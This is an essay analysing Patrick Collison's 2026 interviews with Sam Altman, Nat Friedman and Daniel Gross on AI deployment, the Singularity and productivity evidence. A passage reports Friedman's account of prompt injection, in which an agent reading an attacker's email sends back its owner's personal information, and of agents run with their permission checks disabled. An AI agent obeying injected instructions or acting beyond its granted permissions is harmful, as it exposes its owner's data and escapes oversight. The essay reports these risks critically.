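OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was involved in the GPT-2 release, disagrees. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that "none of it" rested on that belief, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. The dates support Brundage.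 OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published eight months before ChatGPT, already argued that deployment had taught the company far more about misuse than research alone could. Iterative deployment, which Altman now presents as a break with caution, seems to have grown out of cautious, staged releases.

Altman's policy has some support from people who worry about catastrophe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a lab that withholds a model can still use it internally to build the next one. Delay then widens the gap between what the lab has and what the public knows about, and leaves fewer people able to react. The post tentatively advises delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too. OpenAI has not always kept that gap small. Altman told Collison that staff used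 GPT-4 for about eight months before its release, with no outside feedback "to keep us in check", and wondered whether they were in a "collective psychosis". During those months, OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model.

Soares doubts that releasing weak systems prepares anyone for a system so powerful that no one could recover from the first serious mistake. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release changes little. Altman had just told Collison that he couldn't explain why one model crosses a threshold when the previous one hadn't. If models cross thresholds this way, small steps between releases may still bring large jumps in what they can do.

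Altman was probably also thinking of a competitor, Anthropic, which had recently declined to release its Mythos model to the public. He had complained on a podcast about people who want AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Yet OpenAI was also withholding a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out. Two months after the interview, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers cleared by the US government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had requested the limit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models, and that the restrictions ended in July.

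Altman and the people he criticises agree that some models are too dangerous to release to everyone at once. They disagree about which ones and who should decide. Collison ended the interview without asking what would make Altman withhold a model.

### What Collison left out

Collison asked Altman nothing about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), catastrophic risk, AI law or jobs. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported rising public hostility to AI and listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, mass unemployment and human extinction among the dangers that technology executives had been warning about. Collison had spent much of their 2023 interview on safety and regulation.

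Collison didn't follow up on several of Altman's remarks. Altman said he was both afraid of and excited about progress in biotechnology, and that "defensive biotech is about to become very important, unfortunately". Collison next asked about fusion. This is the strangest omission in the interview, because in 2023 Collison himself had talked longest about defending against engineered pathogens. Altman also said that the most effective small companies let AI read every message and record every meeting, and that some regulation would have to change to allow this. Collison didn't ask which regulation, and instead told a story about Tempo, whose small team runs almost everything through an agent in a single Slack channel.

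Collison and Altman also joked about what AI models want, though neither asked how anyone would know whether a model wants anything. Collison had told an agent to buy itself a present for under $20, and it chose a small magazine about web technology. Altman had asked GPT-5.5 what it would like at its launch party and planned to follow its requests, which included a short toast from the people who built it. Collison said there was now "real moral pressure" to do so. Altman found this "a little strange" even though he was convinced that the model didn't really want anything.

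The interview may have been lighter for ordinary reasons. The audience had come to learn about running businesses, and Altman was a late substitute who was also defending himself in court against Musk that week. But Collison found time to ask about management style, difficult employees and supersonic travel.

### Friedman and Gross on the Singularity

The next day both brothers interviewed Friedman and Gross. Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* includes a transcript with better speaker labels than the version described earlier, and it attributes the whole question about automating finance and legal work to John. It still attributes a story about buying a face scanner on eBay to John. The story is evidently Friedman's, since Patrick had just asked Friedman what he last bought there.

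Patrick began with day 120. Friedman agreed that the Singularity had started but said "this is the slow part", because people still have to choose the experiments, discuss the results, hold meetings and sleep. He said every AI lab's main project was to "remove humans from the loop" of improving models. AI would first do what researchers do now, without the breaks, and labs could then run as many artificial researchers as their data centres could hold.

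Friedman worked at only one lab, so his claim about "every" lab is partly a guess, but he was describing the mechanism that Collison's joke about the Singularity depends on. This stage also worries the AI Futures Project most, because an AI with bad goals that runs the research could pass those goals on to its successors. Patrick joked that things hadn't felt slow, and nobody asked who would check the work once people were no longer involved.

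Gross said he didn't know whether the Singularity would raise or lower inflation. The huge sums that people in San Francisco talk about suggest higher prices, but he thought the best precedent was China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which connected a much cheaper producer to the world economy and made many goods cheaper. John asked whether AI would make some things much cheaper while others, such as university tuition, stayed expensive because wages in those sectors have to keep up with wages elsewhere (economists call this the Baumol effect). Gross said "maybe", and that anyone with total conviction about it should get themselves checked. Friedman advised buying next year's computer now because data centres are taking the memory chips, which suggests higher prices, at least for a while.

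When Patrick asked how weird the Singularity would be, Friedman predicted years of "perpetual future shock". AI models had recently found decades-old bugs in heavily used software. Friedman expected defenders to win eventually, because they can test software before they release it, but many older systems would remain exposed in the meantime. Patrick summed this up as "stuff's going to get hacked all the time", and Friedman agreed.

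### Unsafe agents and nervous companies

Patrick prompted Friedman to tell a story about OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model a lasting memory and control of a person's accounts and devices. Friedman had connected his to the cameras in his house and told it to do whatever it took to make him drink more water. It ordered him to the kitchen, watched him finish a bottle and sent him a photograph with the words "Good job". John said Friedman had built the paperclip maximizer, a reference to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips sacrifices everything else to do it.

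John also asked how a mass-market product could be this powerful without hurting people. Friedman said developers can start with something safe and add abilities, or start with something that can do anything and add safety, and that the market had chosen the second. He said everyone he knew ran coding agents with the permission checks switched off. "It's not safe right now," he said. Even the best models remained easy targets for prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. Anyone who could email such an agent might get it to send back its owner's personal information, so Friedman never connected his to an inbox that strangers could write to. Altman had told Patrick the day before that he used OpenClaw, and later Codex, to handle the many messages he receives. If strangers can message him, that may be very close to what Friedman was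 warning against.

Gross added that fear about safety had begun to limit how fast large businesses adopt AI. Patrick said, "I was going to ask you about this actually," but then asked which AI tools the two men found coolest. Gross talked about employees running up large bills for AI, and the fear about safety didn't come up again. Knowing exactly what large companies feared would have been at least as useful to an audience of business owners as a list of tools.

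Patrick raised jobs that day, which he hadn't done with Altman. He asked what Google's headcount would be in three years if it were 100 now. Gross said he was very uncertain. Many people in Silicon Valley expected a much lower number, but he thought well-organised companies might keep as many people and do more with them. He also pointed out that estate agents had survived the internet, although people could have predicted that they would disappear. This is a fair warning about forecasts, but one profession's survival is weak evidence about the effects of a technology meant to do most intellectual work. Patrick didn't follow up, and John asked about finance and legal departments.

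Near the end, Patrick offered the guests a choice of three topics: idolatry, the look of data centres, or open models. Gross chose data centres and argued for making them beautiful. Patrick asked whether this was a response to the "brewing political opposition" to them. Gross said beauty wouldn't fix that, and that companies would have to earn the right to build by benefiting the towns nearby. Patrick then asked whether the same care could apply to the models themselves. Gross said the labs didn't know, since they are used to optimising what they can measure, and asked Patrick for advice. Patrick said the question was "beyond my pay grade" but answered it at length.

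## What Collison says about AI in his own voice

In July 2019, well before he interviewed anyone about AI, Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay in The Atlantic that called for a new field, "progress studies", to work out why science and prosperity advance and how to speed them up. They wanted researchers to study the people, organisations and policies behind past successes and turn the findings into practical advice. Despite his interest in speeding up progress, Collison mostly said for several years that he was unsure about AI.

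### Perplexed in early 2024

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Collison for nearly two hours in *Patrick Collison — Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*, a podcast episode from early 2024. When Patel asked how he was thinking about AI, Collison said that "everyone has to be highly perplexed", because almost nobody had forecast the previous eight years well. He thought the big question was how far the scaling laws would hold. These laws describe how steadily language models have improved as developers add compute and data. He said that how anyone should feel about AI depends on the exact shape of the scaling curves, which nobody knew. The only thing he firmly expected was that adaptability would become much more valuable over the next decade.

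A few minutes earlier, Patel had asked whether biologists should reduce the dangers of biotechnology before advancing it. Collison said that capable people who wanted to start a pandemic could already do it with known techniques, so a lack of new discoveries wasn't holding them back. He was less sure about technology that made existing knowledge easier to use. He asked what would happen if a language model could help anybody make and spread smallpox, and presumed that no law of physics ruled this out. His answer to whether the world would be fine if everyone had such a model was "Maybe, but maybe not." He and Altman hadn't raised this danger in 2023.

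Collison then said that "we don't need crazy AI risks to motivate this", since severe pandemics also occur naturally. He thought research on today's diseases was close to the best preparation for engineered ones, so a purely defensive programme might not look very different from that research. This is plausible for vaccines and treatments, but it doesn't cover measures that only prevent misuse, such as testing a model before release to see whether it can help make a pathogen. His smallpox example mainly supports those measures.

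Patel also raised a common objection to progress studies, that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so a slightly better research funder won't change much. Collison replied that the United States had about 1% as many professional scientists before the Second World War as after it, and still got "a lot of pretty good stuff". He also cited a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, the emergency Covid research funding he ran with Cowen and others. In it, 79% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their normal funding as they liked. He didn't claim their choices would be better, but he suspected that organisation and culture limit science more than money does.

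Collison did not apply this argument to AI. But if he is right, it counts against Altman's hope of fitting a decade of science into a year, because AI would add a lot of research capacity without changing the institutions much.

### Doubts about productivity in 2025

Collison opened Stripe Sessions in May 2025 by calling AI and stablecoins "gale force tailwinds" in a turbulent economy, according to The Irish Times' *Stripe's Patrick Collison praises AI and stable coins* (2025). (Stablecoins are crypto assets tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.) He was much more cautious that year in an interview with Michael Truell, chief executive of the AI code editor Cursor.

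Cursor published that interview, *Patrick Collison on programming languages, AI, and Stripe's biggest engineering decisions* (2025), on 17 July 2025, and the investment firm a16z republished it in February 2026. Collison's answers therefore predate his talk of a Singularity by at least seven months.

Truell asked Collison whether AI was visible in the productivity numbers, according to the transcript in AI + a16z's *Patrick Collison on Stripe's Early Choices, Smalltalk, and What Comes After Coding* (2026). Collison mentioned a new paper that had found no improvement from using language models, but he had read only the abstract and wouldn't vouch for the methods. He said American growth had been somewhat better than expected for two years, but "we certainly don't see any evidence for exponential takeoff". He also doubted that AI explained the good American figures, because anyone in the world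 can use these models and other countries mostly weren't growing faster too. This comparison is useful but not decisive, because businesses in one country may adopt a tool much sooner than businesses elsewhere.

He then cited Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would add half a percentage point a year to GDP growth. Collison said this would add up to a lot over time, but found it interesting that someone he considered an optimist had chosen that figure. When Truell asked whether economists would need new measures, Collison said no, because he believed that if AI greatly enhanced the economy, "it'll show up in GDP". Anyone can therefore check his later claims against official statistics.

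Collison is an investor in Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, according to a16z's page for the episode (Collison and Truell, 2026). Cursor is marketed as a way to make programmers more productive, yet Collison told the company's head that evidence for a wider effect was missing. His doubts are more convincing because he has a stake in the company and voiced them to the person who runs it.

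Truell also asked whether AI had made progress studies unnecessary. Collison thought the field's questions had become more urgent. He rejected the "Panglossian view that AI will just magically solve all the problems", and said that people's decisions about how to use it would matter a great deal. He said that people in 2005 could roughly foresee 2015, but that in 2025 the range of possible futures for 2035 seemed extremely broad.

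### From doubt to the Singularity

On 24 February 2026 both brothers appeared on TBPN, a live technology talk show. Patrick said there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the start of the Singularity, though he added that this might look "completely delusional" in three years. The transcript in The a16z Show's *John and Patrick Collison on Stripe's Growth, Agent Commerce* (2026) has no speaker labels, but the programme's introduction and TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) both credit the line to Patrick.

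Patrick had apparently changed his mind because of Stripe's own data. More businesses had joined Stripe in 2025 than in earlier years, and on average they were doing better. He reasoned that if AI were only producing many flimsy apps, average performance should have fallen as the number of businesses rose. This is a sensible check, but he said that "the average, the median business" was performing better, as if the two were the same. A few AI companies with enormous sales could raise the average even if the typical new business did no better than before. He gave no figures for either measure.

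One of the hosts brought up a survey in which 80% of executives said they were getting no value from AI. "Oh, come on, that's hogwash," Patrick Collison replied, and asked for one executive who wanted a refund. Companies that keep paying for AI probably expect to benefit from it, but their spending doesn't measure how much more they produce. A year earlier, he was willing to take seriously a paper that found no gain.

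He also suggested that software might become "a bit like pizza", made when someone wants it instead of months ahead. Software companies have usually paid once to write a program and then sold it to as many people as possible, which favours a few big winners. If an AI writes a new program for each user, every use costs money, and the big companies' advantage shrinks. He said he didn't know where this would lead.

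Patrick brought up the Singularity again when he opened Stripe Sessions on 29 April, a few hours before interviewing Altman. He said Stripe was being "a bit tongue in cheek with this, of course, but only a bit", according to the transcript in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*. The film shown before he came on stage included his prediction from TBPN but left out the warning that it might prove delusional.

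He then said, "Because of AI, the entire economy is replatforming." Programmers use "replatforming" for moving a system onto a new technical base, and he meant that AI would bring new products, business models and sectors. Stripe's transcript labels the speaker as Patrick, though John talked about the economy replatforming the next morning. Patrick added that every business now had to reinvent its product and how it operates, and that "programmable financial infrastructure" was crucial for both. Stripe sells that infrastructure, so he was promoting its products as well as making a forecast.

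### What Stripe's figures can show

Patrick told the audience that more than 5 million businesses used Stripe and that these businesses had taken $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, up 34% in a year. He compared this with global growth of 2% and concluded that Stripe's customers were "dramatically outpacing the rest of the economy". But Stripe's total also rises when a business moves its payments from another provider, which adds nothing to the world's output.

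He described the $1.9 trillion as equivalent to 1.6% of global GDP. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it isn't Stripe's share of the economy, because GDP counts only the value each business adds, while a payment covers the full price, including what the seller paid its suppliers.

His main evidence was a chart Stripe had never shown publicly, which counted the new businesses launching on its platform each month since 2019. The number jumped at the start of the pandemic, never fell back, and rose sharply at the beginning of 2026. Some of that rise could come from Stripe winning customers from competitors, and some from AI agents, which make it easy to add payments to a small project. Will Gaybrick, Stripe's president of technology and business, followed with a chart of Stripe's command-line tool, which lets programmers control Stripe by typing instructions. Its use had barely changed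 for years before it shot up in early 2026, which he attributed to agents. Growth caused by agents would be a real effect of AI, but it is better evidence of how many things people launch than of how much those things are worth.

On TBPN, a host suggested that Stripe's customers might be more forward-looking than other companies. One of the Collison brothers, almost certainly Patrick, agreed that there was "some of that composition effect" and explained that older companies often choose Stripe when they start something new. Stripe therefore sees their new projects, but any decline in their older business may appear only in another company's data.

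Stripe had some evidence from outside its own platform. Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, joined John Collison on stage for his 30 April keynote, *Indexing the economy*, and said that new business registrations were up 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. They were rising in the United States too, although almost all the recent American growth came from businesses with no employees. These figures make it unlikely that the upturn on Patrick's chart comes only from Stripe taking customers from competitors. They don't show how much of the increase AI caused, and millions of people working alone can start businesses without adding much to national output.

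Official productivity figures are a better guide to the wider economy. American output per hour has lately grown by roughly 2% to 3% a year, which is respectable but nothing like the curve on Patrick's chart.

GDP, the measure he chose in 2025, doesn't help him much either. The 2% global growth he cited doesn't indicate a takeoff, but it apparently covers 2025, before the date he picked for the Singularity. Growth since then is hard to interpret because spending on data centres counts towards GDP as soon as companies build them, whether or not their AI ever makes anyone more productive.

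John offered an explanation for the gap. Thomas Edison began supplying electricity to lower Manhattan in 1882, but factories had been designed around steam engines, and American productivity didn't take off until the 1910s, after owners had rebuilt them. Computers also took a long time to show up in the statistics. John suspected that AI would be much quicker than electricity. He may be right, and Patrick had also told Truell that new technology takes time to spread. But one would expect ordinary productivity figures at this stage whether or not AI is going to transform the economy later, so the history gives little reason to believe Patrick's claim, even though it explains why the figures don't refute it.

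CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI economy* credits Patrick with saying that productivity is accelerating again, that "the great stagnation seems to be over", and that business creation on Stripe nearly doubled in the year to March 2026. But CEOInterviews attributes the line about doubling to Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, in an excerpt from his conversation with Patrick. The site is too unreliable about who is speaking to settle what Patrick thinks.

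### Risk and regulation

FedScoop confirms that Collison attended a forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators held on 24 October 2023. The forum is the most promising place to look for his views on AI policy, but the document that Schumer's office posted under his name in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* is only a biography. It covers Stripe, the Arc Institute, Fast Grants and progress studies, and gives no opinion on AI.

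The senators met their guests in private. Henshall (2023), who covered the forum for TIME, reports that Schumer asked who agreed that AI innovation would need significant federal funding. Every hand went up, according to an academic who was there. Collison presumably raised his, but he could support funding without taking a position on the dangers of AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said he had tried to raise the "reckless race toward superintelligence" and that another attendee had shut him down. Henshall doesn't name that attendee or attribute any remark to Collison.

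No public statement has turned up in which Collison says how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, whether he worries about alignment, or which AI laws he would support. The smallpox example he gave Patel is the closest he has come to discussing a catastrophic risk from AI, and he proposed no rule to deal with it. His silence on the rest is not evidence that he is worried or that he is unconcerned.

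In the interview with Patel, Collison asked whether the law would hold owners responsible for AI agents that spend money, and how liability would work. Payment companies have to know which person is behind a transaction, to prevent money laundering, and he said this was "murkier" with an agent. He suggested that crypto might play a role because it is in practice exempt from those rules. This is a surprising idea from the head of a regulated payments company, since an exemption would make it harder to find out who was responsible for an agent's spending.

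Collison also expected agents to become independent so gradually that people would hardly notice. Two years later Gaybrick told the Sessions audience that the age of agents had arrived "in a matter of weeks". That day Stripe launched a wallet that lets agents spend money, with the owner approving every purchase. That requirement will be hard to maintain if agents trade as much as Patrick expects. On TBPN he said the world would need payment systems that could handle billions of transactions a second, which is too many for people to approve individually. (TBPN Digest credits John with that estimate, but in the transcript the next speaker responds by talking about Patrick.)
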